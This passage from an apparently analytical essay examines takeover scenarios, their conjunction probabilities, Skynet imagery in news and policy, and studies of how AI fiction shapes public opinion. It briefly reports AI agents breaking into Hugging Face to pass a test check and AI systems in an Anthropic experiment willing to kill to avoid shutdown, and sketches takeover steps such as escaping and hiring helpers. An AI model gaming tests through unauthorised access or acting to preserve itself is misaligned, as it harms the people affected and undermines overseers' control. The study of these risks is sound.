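All three stories have many steps, which makes them less likely than they feel. A reader may find every step of a story believable even when the whole story probably won't happen. If a takeover needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 35 per cent.

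People, including professionals, are bad at noticing that adding detail to a prediction can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future with both events also includes the break in relations. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break.

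Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe a sceptic who applies this conjunction problem to AI risk in general, arguing that a failure at any step "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI already does harm and that a harmless system in the wrong hands could be a disaster. That may be true, but it concerns harm rather than extinction, and it doesn't answer the objection that each uncertain step makes extinction less likely.

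One better reply is that people tend to set the later probabilities too low because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A machine that has escaped, earned money and hired helpers has shown that it is good at such tasks, so its next step may have a 95 per cent chance of success. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and the other nine have 95 per cent each, the chance that all ten succeed is about 50 per cent. Another reply is that a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

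The other reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, is that the story shows only one of many paths to the same outcome. If Sable fails to steal money, it might earn some. Suppose six of the ten steps can each happen in any of three independent ways, and each way has an 80 per cent chance of working. All three ways fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, so the chance of getting through all six steps is 0.992⁶, or about 95 per cent, and hardly depends on whether any particular method works.

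But the remaining four steps may have no substitutes. In every version of the story, somebody must build a capable enough machine, the machine must want something that conflicts with human survival, its makers must miss this or carry on regardless, and everyone else must fail to stop it in time. If each of these steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all four is about 41 per cent, and the chance of the whole scenario is about 39 per cent. Adding more ways to steal money could not raise the total above 41 per cent. The chess comparison has the same limit, since it is convincing only if the stronger player is already at the board and playing to win. A reader who finds Sable's virus far-fetched is objecting to one of the six replaceable steps, and the story could use another weapon instead. Changing the plot would not answer a reader who doubts that a machine could get so far ahead of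 its makers, because that step is one of the four.

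## How the stories travel through news, campaigns and government

Few people will ever check the steps of Sable's takeover, but most have come across Skynet. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Even those respondents have probably picked up some of the Terminator story, because journalists, campaigners and officials keep repeating parts of it, such as a picture of a metal skull, a headline about Judgment Day, or the name Skynet.

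### Headlines and pictures

In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, around the time the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, compare the break-in to the alien queen learning to use a lift in *Aliens*, the velociraptors opening a door in *Jurassic Park*, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. In the first two scenes, something dangerous gets past a barrier that people were relying on, much as the agents did. The comparison doesn't explain why the agents broke in, which was to satisfy a check on a test.

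Kellman and Bahr write that the Skynet of the films is not at hand, and that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, was probably not trying to warn anyone, since legend has it that the idea came from a fever dream. But their article begins "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us", and *Fortune* ran it under a headline with the same claim, so someone who reads only the headline misses the qualification. Nobody quoted in the article uses the phrase "Skynet Day", so it may have been less common than the headline suggests.

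The phrase soon reached an international database. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) is an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Many agents had broken into Hugging Face before OpenAI's alarm of 19 July. The entry's AI-generated summary instead describes a single rogue system escaping, as in the film, and dates the hack to 22 July, the day of public alarm. Anyone who built a timeline from this entry would get the date wrong, though the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views.

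Editors were illustrating news about AI with film images by 2014. In May that year, delegates from 87 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and kill their own targets. *The Wall Street Journal* headlined its report "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" and illustrated it with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a similar headline and a picture from *The Terminator*. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who attended the meeting, collected these examples in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Carpenter points out that editors, not authors, normally choose the headlines and pictures for opinion pieces, and that several authors were dismayed to see their arguments illustrated with Hollywood images.

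A new film can also prompt an article. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out, the World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) quoted Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, who called the danger from human-level AI "an unrealistic prospect" because progress was still confined to specific skills in controlled settings. The article added that this was unlikely to reassure everyone, then turned to five killer robots from cinema history, starting with *Metropolis*.

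By September 2026, journalists were treating films about killer AI as evidence of foresight. On 20 September the American public radio network NPR broadcast a discussion of them titled *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026). NPR's summary is that these works "feel more real than ever", which is a reasonable description of how it felt after a summer of break-ins. "Hollywood saw it coming" is a stronger claim, and it leaves out all the plots that haven't happened, including the time travel in *The Terminator*.

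People can use the same films to dismiss a warning and later to support it. In an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), a writer who had warned about AI for more than a decade recalls that the standard response was "science fiction", then says we are now creating a "Terminator-style scenario". The piece also reduces Anthropic's experiment with the man trapped in the server room to AI systems that were "willing to kill to survive in testing". This description is not exactly false, but it makes the contrived experiment sound much more like the film than it was.

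"Skynet" works well as shorthand partly because it no longer refers to anything very specific. Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, a program that the Israeli military uses to rank people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. One Reddit user wrote "Skynet is Here" after Lavender became public. The military says that its analysts examine each target independently, together with senior officers. Critics allege that they do so too hastily, but even if that is true, Lavender does what its operators want and is not a runaway machine. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of weapons becoming able to decide to kill before people have agreed on rules for them. Two Terminator films have therefore supplied names for agents that cheated on a test, a list of human targets, and a weapon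 that nobody had yet deployed.

### Counting films and articles

It is hard to say how often films present AI as a threat. The film database IMDb lists 186 feature films from 2014 to 2024 under the tag "artificial intelligence". When the eleven most popular are sorted by theme, those from before 2020 are mostly hopeful about AI, while the later ones more often express anxiety about unemployment, ethics and manipulation by algorithms. But with only five or six films in each period, reclassifying a couple of them could remove the trend. *Ex Machina*, in which the robot leaves one man dead and another locked up, also came out during the hopeful period.

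An informal count of 61 AI films on the blog Fictionphile gives a different result, with only a minority ending in completed catastrophe. More often the machine rises up, people panic, and someone shuts it down. Both results could be right, since a film in which a computer kills a hundred people before someone unplugs it is frightening but doesn't end in doom. Fictionphile's sample is not random and its categories are one blogger's judgment, so the exact proportion means little.

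Students at SWPS University in Warsaw tried a more systematic method in *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023). They coded Western science-fiction films and series along opposed pairs such as cooperation and conflict, or trust and distrust, though they admit they chose the works partly by intuition. Alek Tarkowski of the Open Future Foundation notes in an accompanying commentary that they found very few worlds in which people and machines trust each other as equals.

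All three counts include only films where AI matters to the plot, so they make AI in films look more dramatic than it is, in both directions. A film in which a computer schedules trains without trouble is unlikely to be tagged "artificial intelligence". Films about frightening AI do seem to be in demand. Marketplace's *Why AI is Hollywood's favorite monster* (2024) describes films about rogue bots as more popular than ever, citing *M3GAN* (2022), about a murderous doll, and *AfrAId* (2024), about a killer smart-home device.

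News coverage, at least before 2020, was more cheerful. Kelley and colleagues summarise two analyses of it. In the first, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found that thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, although worries about losing control of it grew in the last few years of that period. The second did not support the common belief that news media are biased against AI. One likely reason for the optimism is that companies supplied much of the news. In a 2018 study of British coverage for the Reuters Institute, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were tied to industry products or announcements.

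Later coverage seems to be darker. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, in *How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI* (2024), analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger. The articles end three years before Skynet Day, so they don't show how reporters covered the 2026 incidents.

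These studies of the news also leave out pictures, because they analyse only words. An article about a hospital's new scanning software would count as positive even if an editor had put a red-eyed skeleton above it. That may explain part of the gap between the counts and the common impression that the press is obsessed with killer robots, since many people see the picture and the headline but never read the text.

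### Two presidents at Camp David

The American presidents Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden are each said to have made policy because of a film he had watched. The evidence is better for Reagan.

On Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened, Reagan watched it at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. The next Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, Reagan put his notes aside, described the plot to a group of advisers and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first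 presidential directive on computer security.

The screening and the directive are well documented, and Kaplan traces a series of memos and studies from one to the other. Without the film, the directive might have come later or not at all, but officials already had plenty of other reasons to act. NSDD-145 replaced a 1977 directive on protecting telephone traffic, which Jimmy Carter had signed largely because the Soviet Union was intercepting American calls. The Pentagon had opened a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had entered dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. When a House subcommittee held a hearing on break-ins that September, its chairman, Dan Glickman, began by showing about four minutes of *WarGames*.

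The film also owed its most worrying detail to an expert. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, whether a teenager could plausibly dial into a secure defence computer. Ware told them that even such a computer might have an outside line so that officers could work from home at weekends. He had been warning officials about remote access to computers since 1967, but the warning seems to have reached the president only through the film, sixteen years later.

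NSDD-145 deals with interception and unauthorised access, and it put the NSA in charge of protecting a wide range of government computers. Congress thought this went too far and took responsibility for civilian systems away from the agency in 1987. The directive contains nothing about a computer that tries to launch missiles by itself. The part of *WarGames* that reached policy was the boy breaking into a computer by modem, not the runaway machine. This makes the case a rather poor example of the influence that stories about rogue AI can have, although people often cite it as one.

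Biden watched a film about a true runaway AI, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, an AI called the Entity sinks a Russian submarine in the opening minutes and later infiltrates the world's intelligence networks. The Associated Press reported the viewing on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Reed said only that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

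The film is unlikely to have prompted the White House's work on AI, which began before its release. Biden's staff published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and Biden dropped in on a meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software can clone a voice from three seconds of recording, which may well have alarmed him more than the film's plot did.

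The text of the order offers only slightly more evidence of the film's influence. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and to share their safety tests, and it also covered discrimination, fraud, jobs and privacy. One clause in its definition of the most powerful models mentions evading human control through deception, which is roughly what the Entity does. But researchers had been writing about that risk for decades, so the clause need not have come from the film. The film may have made Biden more impatient with his staff or more willing to spend time on the subject. Reed's anecdote isn't enough to establish this, and he told it on the day of the signing, when the White House wanted attention for the order. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

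Both stories are also subject to selection bias. Reagan watched more than 350 films as president, so a few were bound to come shortly before a decision on a related subject, and hardly anyone has looked for the films that changed nothing. Reagan's question to Vessey makes the *WarGames* case more than a coincidence, because it shows him using the film at work and getting an answer. Nobody has reported a similar exchange involving Biden.

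### The campaign that tried to drop the Terminator

In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter studied whether activists, who might seem to have the most to gain from frightening films, use them. The study draws on in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and observation of key events in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Carpenter's earlier article, *The SkyNet factor*, describes much of what the campaigners did.

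Science fiction at first slowed the campaign against autonomous weapons. Scientists had been warning about these weapons since about 2007, and in 2009 some of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. When the committee asked disarmament NGOs for help, the NGOs declined because they expected people to treat the issue as fantasy or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, did not launch until April 2013.

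The campaigners had good reason to worry. A writer in *Forbes* accused the campaign of scaremongering, and one at NBC News asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" might hold back technology that could save lives. Carpenter recounts in Good Authority that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor of the 2014 Geneva meeting. Those who brought up science fiction were defenders of autonomous weapons who wanted to make the other side look hysterical. Nils Melzer, an expert from a Geneva security institute, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" rather than demonise the weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin accused the coalition of relying on pathos and hype.

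The campaigners adopted the insult, using "killer robots" in their name and press releases because ordinary people would understand the term. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared the tactic to Tyrion Lannister's advice in *Game of Thrones* to wear a hostile name as armour. He argued that people would be thinking about science fiction even if campaigners never mentioned it, so it was better to address it first and then move on to the real world. When speaking to governments and military lawyers, the campaigners talked about "fully autonomous weapons", the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and "meaningful human control". Their mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham.

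The campaigners said they were "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue. That seems right about their arguments to governments, which Carpenter could observe, but it is less convincing about their publicity. Carpenter's 2016 study lists two articles from early 2014 by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch. Editors may have chosen the second title, but the campaign seems to have chosen the first itself. Wareham also told Carpenter that they kept repeating that they were "not talking about the Terminator", so their denials also kept mentioning it. In Good Authority, researchers who ran a later survey experiment on the campaign's language count the name "killer robots" itself as a borrowing from popular culture.

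Still, Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributes most of the science-fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers outside the campaign. The post also describes how friendly jokes about films can ease an argument and remind opponents that they grew up with the same stories. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) adds that American fiction includes many kinds of armed robot, and asks why the uprising became the usual image. Carpenter guesses that people were already uneasy about machines that kill and picked the story that matched. If so, the films gave the campaign a way to describe a fear that would have existed anyway.

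### Distraction or a way in

Many researchers who study the present effects of AI think this vocabulary does harm. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that such talk diverted attention from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. Legislators have limited time, and hearings about machine takeovers leave less of it for problems such as biased hiring software. Companies may also prefer to discuss takeovers, because nobody can sue them for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

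The other side thinks that a vivid danger gets politicians into the room, and that once there they can deal with duller ones. Biden's order is some support for this, because it covers discrimination and fraud at greater length than loss of control. So is the European Union's AI Act. In a commentary in the SWPS study, Anna Mazgal of Wikimedia Europe asks whether proposals to ban certain uses of AI came from evidence or from members of the European Parliament having seen *RoboCop*. Tarkowski goes further and suggests that the Act imagines a coming rebellion of machines, though he concedes that it never says so directly. Neither offers any evidence about what legislators watched. But the bans that Mazgal mentions, on social scoring and predictive policing, concern what officials do to citizens with obedient software. If *RoboCop* was behind them, it directed Parliament towards present harms.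 (It is, after all, a film about a company that takes over a police force.)

Articles that begin with a film often move on to present-day problems too. Kellman and Bahr move from Skynet to Lavender, jobs and mental health in one article. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz told *Politico*, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Nellis (2026), a Democratic strategist who had sold an AI company, replied in an angry newsletter, *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, that perhaps nobody should build them. The newsletter soon turns to unemployment, data centres and water pollution. These articles suggest that writers can consider runaway AI and present harms together, but a few articles can't show how the stories affect laws, budgets or readers' concern about present harms. Researchers have tested the effect on readers' concern with experiments.

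Cruz's remark suggests that the imagery need not lead to regulation. He accepts the killer robots and argues only about who should own them. According to Nellis, he was arguing for leaving the industry alone. A frightening picture of a weapon can persuade one politician to ban it and another to build it first, as governments found with nuclear weapons.

The more specific risk is that the picture leads people to draw the line in the wrong place. Kellman and Bahr observe that the conventional red line for military AI seems to be the point at which humans play no part in targeting and killing. The Terminator is well over that line, but Lavender is permitted as long as an officer approves each strike, however briefly the officer considers it. Campaigners tried to close this gap with the phrase "meaningful human control", but people still have to argue about what counts as "meaningful", and images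 from films are little help with that.

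## What surveys and experiments show about audiences

People who argue about whether killer-robot films distract the public usually assume that the films change what the public thinks. This assumption combines several claims: that people know the stories, that they fear what the stories show, that the stories cause the fear, and that the stories limit what people can imagine. One can be true without the others, since someone can know the plot of *The Terminator* and not fear AI, or fear AI because of a news report or a lost job.

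### Who knows the stories and who is afraid

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK through an online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. They tested four hopes and four fears about AI, pairing each hope with a fear about the same thing. For example, people who want AI to do their chores may also lose their jobs to it, and people who want it to strengthen their army may find that it turns on them. Respondents saw the eight statements in random order and weren't told which the researchers regarded as hopes.

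| What AI might do | Type | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | Hope | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | Fear | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | Hope | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | Fear | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | Hope | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
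| Become better company than people | Fear | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let us live forever | Hope | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human | Fear | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

On a ten-point scale, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10. Only an easier life and living forever excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend worried nearly three times as many people as it excited.

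The statement about computers becoming more powerful than us comes closest to a runaway-machine story. Almost half of respondents had heard of the idea and almost half were concerned about it, but fewer than a third thought it likely, and only about a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetimes. Men and better-off respondents were more likely to have heard of it. The class difference surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often illustrate harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator.

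These figures are weaker evidence about fiction than they seem. The statement doesn't mention disobedience or escape, so someone might agree with it because computers play better chess than people. The researchers also asked whether people had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", which includes the news. When they asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title was in the question, and only two named *The Terminator*.

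American answers were similar. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. More than a quarter mentioned robots, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. But only 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56, about 3 per cent, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. People may know the story well without thinking of it first, and many answers were only a word or two long.

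The figure is much higher in a poll that Kelley and colleagues cite, where 58 per cent of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media. The poll counts all three together, so it doesn't show how much people learn from films.

Experts seem to worry less about AI than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 short descriptions of what AI might do. One was that AI considers humans a threat, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. Across all 71, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. Most of the experts have presumably seen the same films as everyone else, so exposure to films is unlikely to explain the difference. It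 might instead come from the experts' knowledge, or from the fact that people who dislike AI rarely choose careers in it.

### Fans choose the films

Researchers have tried several times to find out whether films cause fear by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't, and the results conflict.

Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of their respondents again in September 2020. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March nor any change in it by September, except in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, regular viewers were more favourable to AI in September than non-viewers (2.89 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4), after allowing for their opinions in March. But regular viewers who often talked about technology scored lower (1.77) than those who hardly ever did (2.65).

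The researchers suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive, made the friendly machines in films seem more believable, while people talked mostly about the menacing ones. They had predicted the effect of news but not of conversation, so their explanation for conversation is more of a guess. Together, these combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in opinion. The survey question also didn't distinguish between kinds of science fiction, so watching *Star Trek*'s helpful android Data counted the same as watching a film about Skynet.

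In February 2024 the survey company Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't yet exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. Regular science-fiction viewers supported both more than other people did. If frightening stories simply made viewers afraid of a technology, we would expect these viewers to be less supportive of mind uploading, because the television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned as servants and repeatedly electrocuted.

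The pattern reverses for autonomous weapons. In a study of 1,000 Americans that they published in 2018 and summarised in Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to such weapons. The link appeared only among the most devoted viewers.

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) used focus groups and an online survey of 1,222 Americans to study whether people believed what they watched. The survey ran in about April 2020, judging by the data file that Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021) deposited. People's beliefs about AI in entertainment correlated with their beliefs about real AI. Those who found the films realistic were more inclined to picture AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches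 people. But the cause could run in either direction, since a person who already expects a robot uprising will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic.

The viewers in all these comparisons chose their own films, which makes it hard to tell whether the films changed their opinions. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 love gadgets. Eighty per cent of them watch science fiction, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else, and 70 per cent of them support AI, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. Suppose also that watching the films has no effect on support for AI. The town then has 380 viewers, of whom 224 support AI, or 59 per cent, and 620 non-viewers, of whom 266 support AI, or 43 per cent. A survey would find a gap of 16 percentage points, and a careless reader would conclude that science fiction makes people support AI.

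The bias can also make films seem to cause more fear than they do, if people who already distrust computers enjoy films that agree with them. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing people of the same age, education, politics and so on, but they can correct only for what they have measured. Interviewing the same people twice helps because it accounts for each person's initial attitude. It only partly solves the problem, since the gadget lovers might also have been growing more positive about AI faster than other people.

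### Labels, pictures and headlines

In an experiment, researchers avoid self-selection by choosing at random who sees what. The simplest experiments vary only a few words. In 2013 Carpenter had the polling company YouGov survey 1,000 US citizens, asking half about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". Carpenter reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40 per cent strongly.

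With 500 people in each half, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about 6 percentage points. The test therefore rules out a large effect of the words "killer robots", but not a small one. It is still evidence against the critics' claim that campaigners were frightening the public with the name. Carpenter, who also interviewed the campaigners, thinks the weapons themselves frighten people.

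Young and Carpenter later tested the label again and added a test of priming. Half of the respondents went through a list of hit films and series, several with killer robots, before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons. The other half saw the list afterwards. Neither the label nor the list had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, so the study doesn't support Yudkowsky's worry about priming.

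The devoted viewers were again the exception, because they opposed the weapons more strongly when the list came first. This is better evidence of an effect than their general dislike of the weapons, because the researchers randomized the question order. But these viewers were a small part of the sample, and results from small subgroups often fail to replicate. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whether to kill.

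Pictures may affect opinions of AI more than labels do, at least when the accompanying text agrees with them. Brewer and colleagues describe an experiment that some of them published in 2021, in which people saw images of either menacing AI, such as Skynet, or friendly helper robots. They also read a text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger that might get out of control. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing image with a worrying text, and highest among those who saw a friendly image with a hopeful one. An editor who puts a menacing image above an alarming article may therefore be strengthening the article's effect. The image's effect is less clear when the article is about something like hospital software.

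In a 2018 University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev found that reading short texts about AI hardly changed people's opinions of it. The main exception was a text that combined the hopeful and worrying views, which made people feel more positive. In their answers, participants mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from films. They seem to have already had these images in mind before the study, which may be one reason the texts had so little effect.

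Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the UK. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

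This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which concern is a fixed quantity and one fear displaces another. It is weaker evidence about politics, because respondents can rate every danger as serious, while legislators have to divide their time among them. Exposure to the headlines was also brief, and they were presented as news, not fiction.

### Whole films and longer stories

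For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people a complete film, which most researchers have not done. In the mid-2010s the team, mostly based at a German university, recruited 65 students and analysed answers from 56, most of them women in their early twenties. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. All 56 then answered questions about robots that care for old people, and answered most of the same questions again about two weeks later.

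Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a care robot would do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference lasted. But they were only 0.16 of a point more willing to use one than the other students, and the margin of error ran from about a third of a point less willing to two-thirds of a point more. The results don't really show that the film made viewers more accepting, though Appel and colleagues conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology.

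The claim that the film increased acceptance is based on an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 of a point more agreement that care robots suited the person's own principles, and each point of that agreement went with 0.79 of a point more willingness to use one. Multiplying the three numbers gives an effect of about 0.30. Only the first number comes from a randomized comparison. The other two are correlations, and the last is between questions so similar that almost anyone would answer them alike. The researchers suggest that clarity may have made some students keener on care robots and others more reluctant.

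They also point out that a film about dangerous technology might have had the opposite effect. Frank's robot is a helpful companion, so the study can't show how a film about Colossus would affect viewers. It does show that people can learn from a film what a machine is for, but they may learn less from a fantastic story than from an ordinary one. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and colleagues (2014) in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less when the story had a fantastic setting.

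In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested the effects of popular dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*. In three experiments, people exposed to these stories were more willing to say that radical political action, especially violence, could be justified. They didn't trust the government less or feel less able to influence politics, although many critics had expected both. Fiction can evidently change political attitudes, though not necessarily the ones people worry about.

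It isn't clear how far this applies to stories about machines. The oppressors in *The Hunger Games* are human, and rebellion against them works. Colossus shoots people who resist it and is still in charge when the film ends, so viewers might conclude that resistance is useless. They might also decide that governments should never build such a machine, a political attitude that Jones and Paris didn't measure. Agreeing on a questionnaire that violence can be justified is also very different from taking part in it.

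### Vivid disasters and thin utopias

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied what people are able to picture, whereas the studies above measure what people think is true, likely or desirable. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. They held 30 interviews before ChatGPT launched, between October 2021 and April 2022, and 30 after, between October 2024 and February 2025. Three-quarters of the students said they didn't like science fiction.

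Each student imagined a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and also said what they expected to happen. Keeping expectations separate is the study's best feature, because people can describe a robot war in detail without believing it will happen.

The students found bad futures easy to describe. One described people fleeing through flames in a civil war against robots, followed by a robot dictatorship with the surviving humans in small settlements, and added that this was probably from some film. About a third used a title as shorthand (one said only "Like the Matrix!") and assumed that the interviewer would fill in the rest.

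Most descriptions of good futures were short and general, with better healthcare and education, safer countries, and robots that washed the dishes. Some students gave more detail, often by extending technology they already knew, such as robot vacuum cleaners or voice-controlled lights. Their good futures tended to resemble present-day life with better appliances. Vicsek and Pinter use the term "imagination gap" for people's ability to picture bad AI futures in far more detail than good ones. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to describe.

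Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without being asked about it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it too. Some people who had not watched the films were still influenced by them. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," and another knew about machine takeovers from friends and internet jokes.

Few of the students treated the films as forecasts, though. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated problems that could really happen. One said films had a little truth in them but were "terribly amplified". The students tended to place the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few found the films so one-sided that they became more hopeful about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. This would make the influence of films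 hard to detect in a survey, because average opinion may not change if a film frightens some viewers and reassures others.

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's launch relied less on films and more on their own experience than those interviewed earlier. They also talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by software. Some thought ChatGPT made the films more believable, while others thought using it showed how exaggerated the films were. The earlier students had often assumed that machines would never be creative, but hardly anyone interviewed after the launch did.

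Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that sixty students from one city can't represent Hungary or the world. The differences between the two sets of interviews may also partly reflect which students took part. A more serious problem is that the cause of the gap is uncertain. Vicsek and Pinter attribute it to the shortage of detailed stories about good futures, and many students agreed. But one student said that a disaster has more dramatic potential than a world where everyone is satisfied. If so, bad futures are easier to describe for the same reason they are easier to film, and the gap might exist even without films.

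Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine the best and worst futures of something that film-makers have mostly ignored, such as dentistry. If people described the bad futures as vividly as they do for robots, and the good ones as briefly, films would be a poor explanation. People may also describe good futures with robots briefly because they expect only modest benefits. In the British survey, an easier daily life was the outcome that most people thought likely, and a benefit such as less housework takes few words to describe.

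Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters for politics because people who can describe only what they want to avoid may let companies decide what to build. They recommend backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. That seems worth trying whatever causes the gap.

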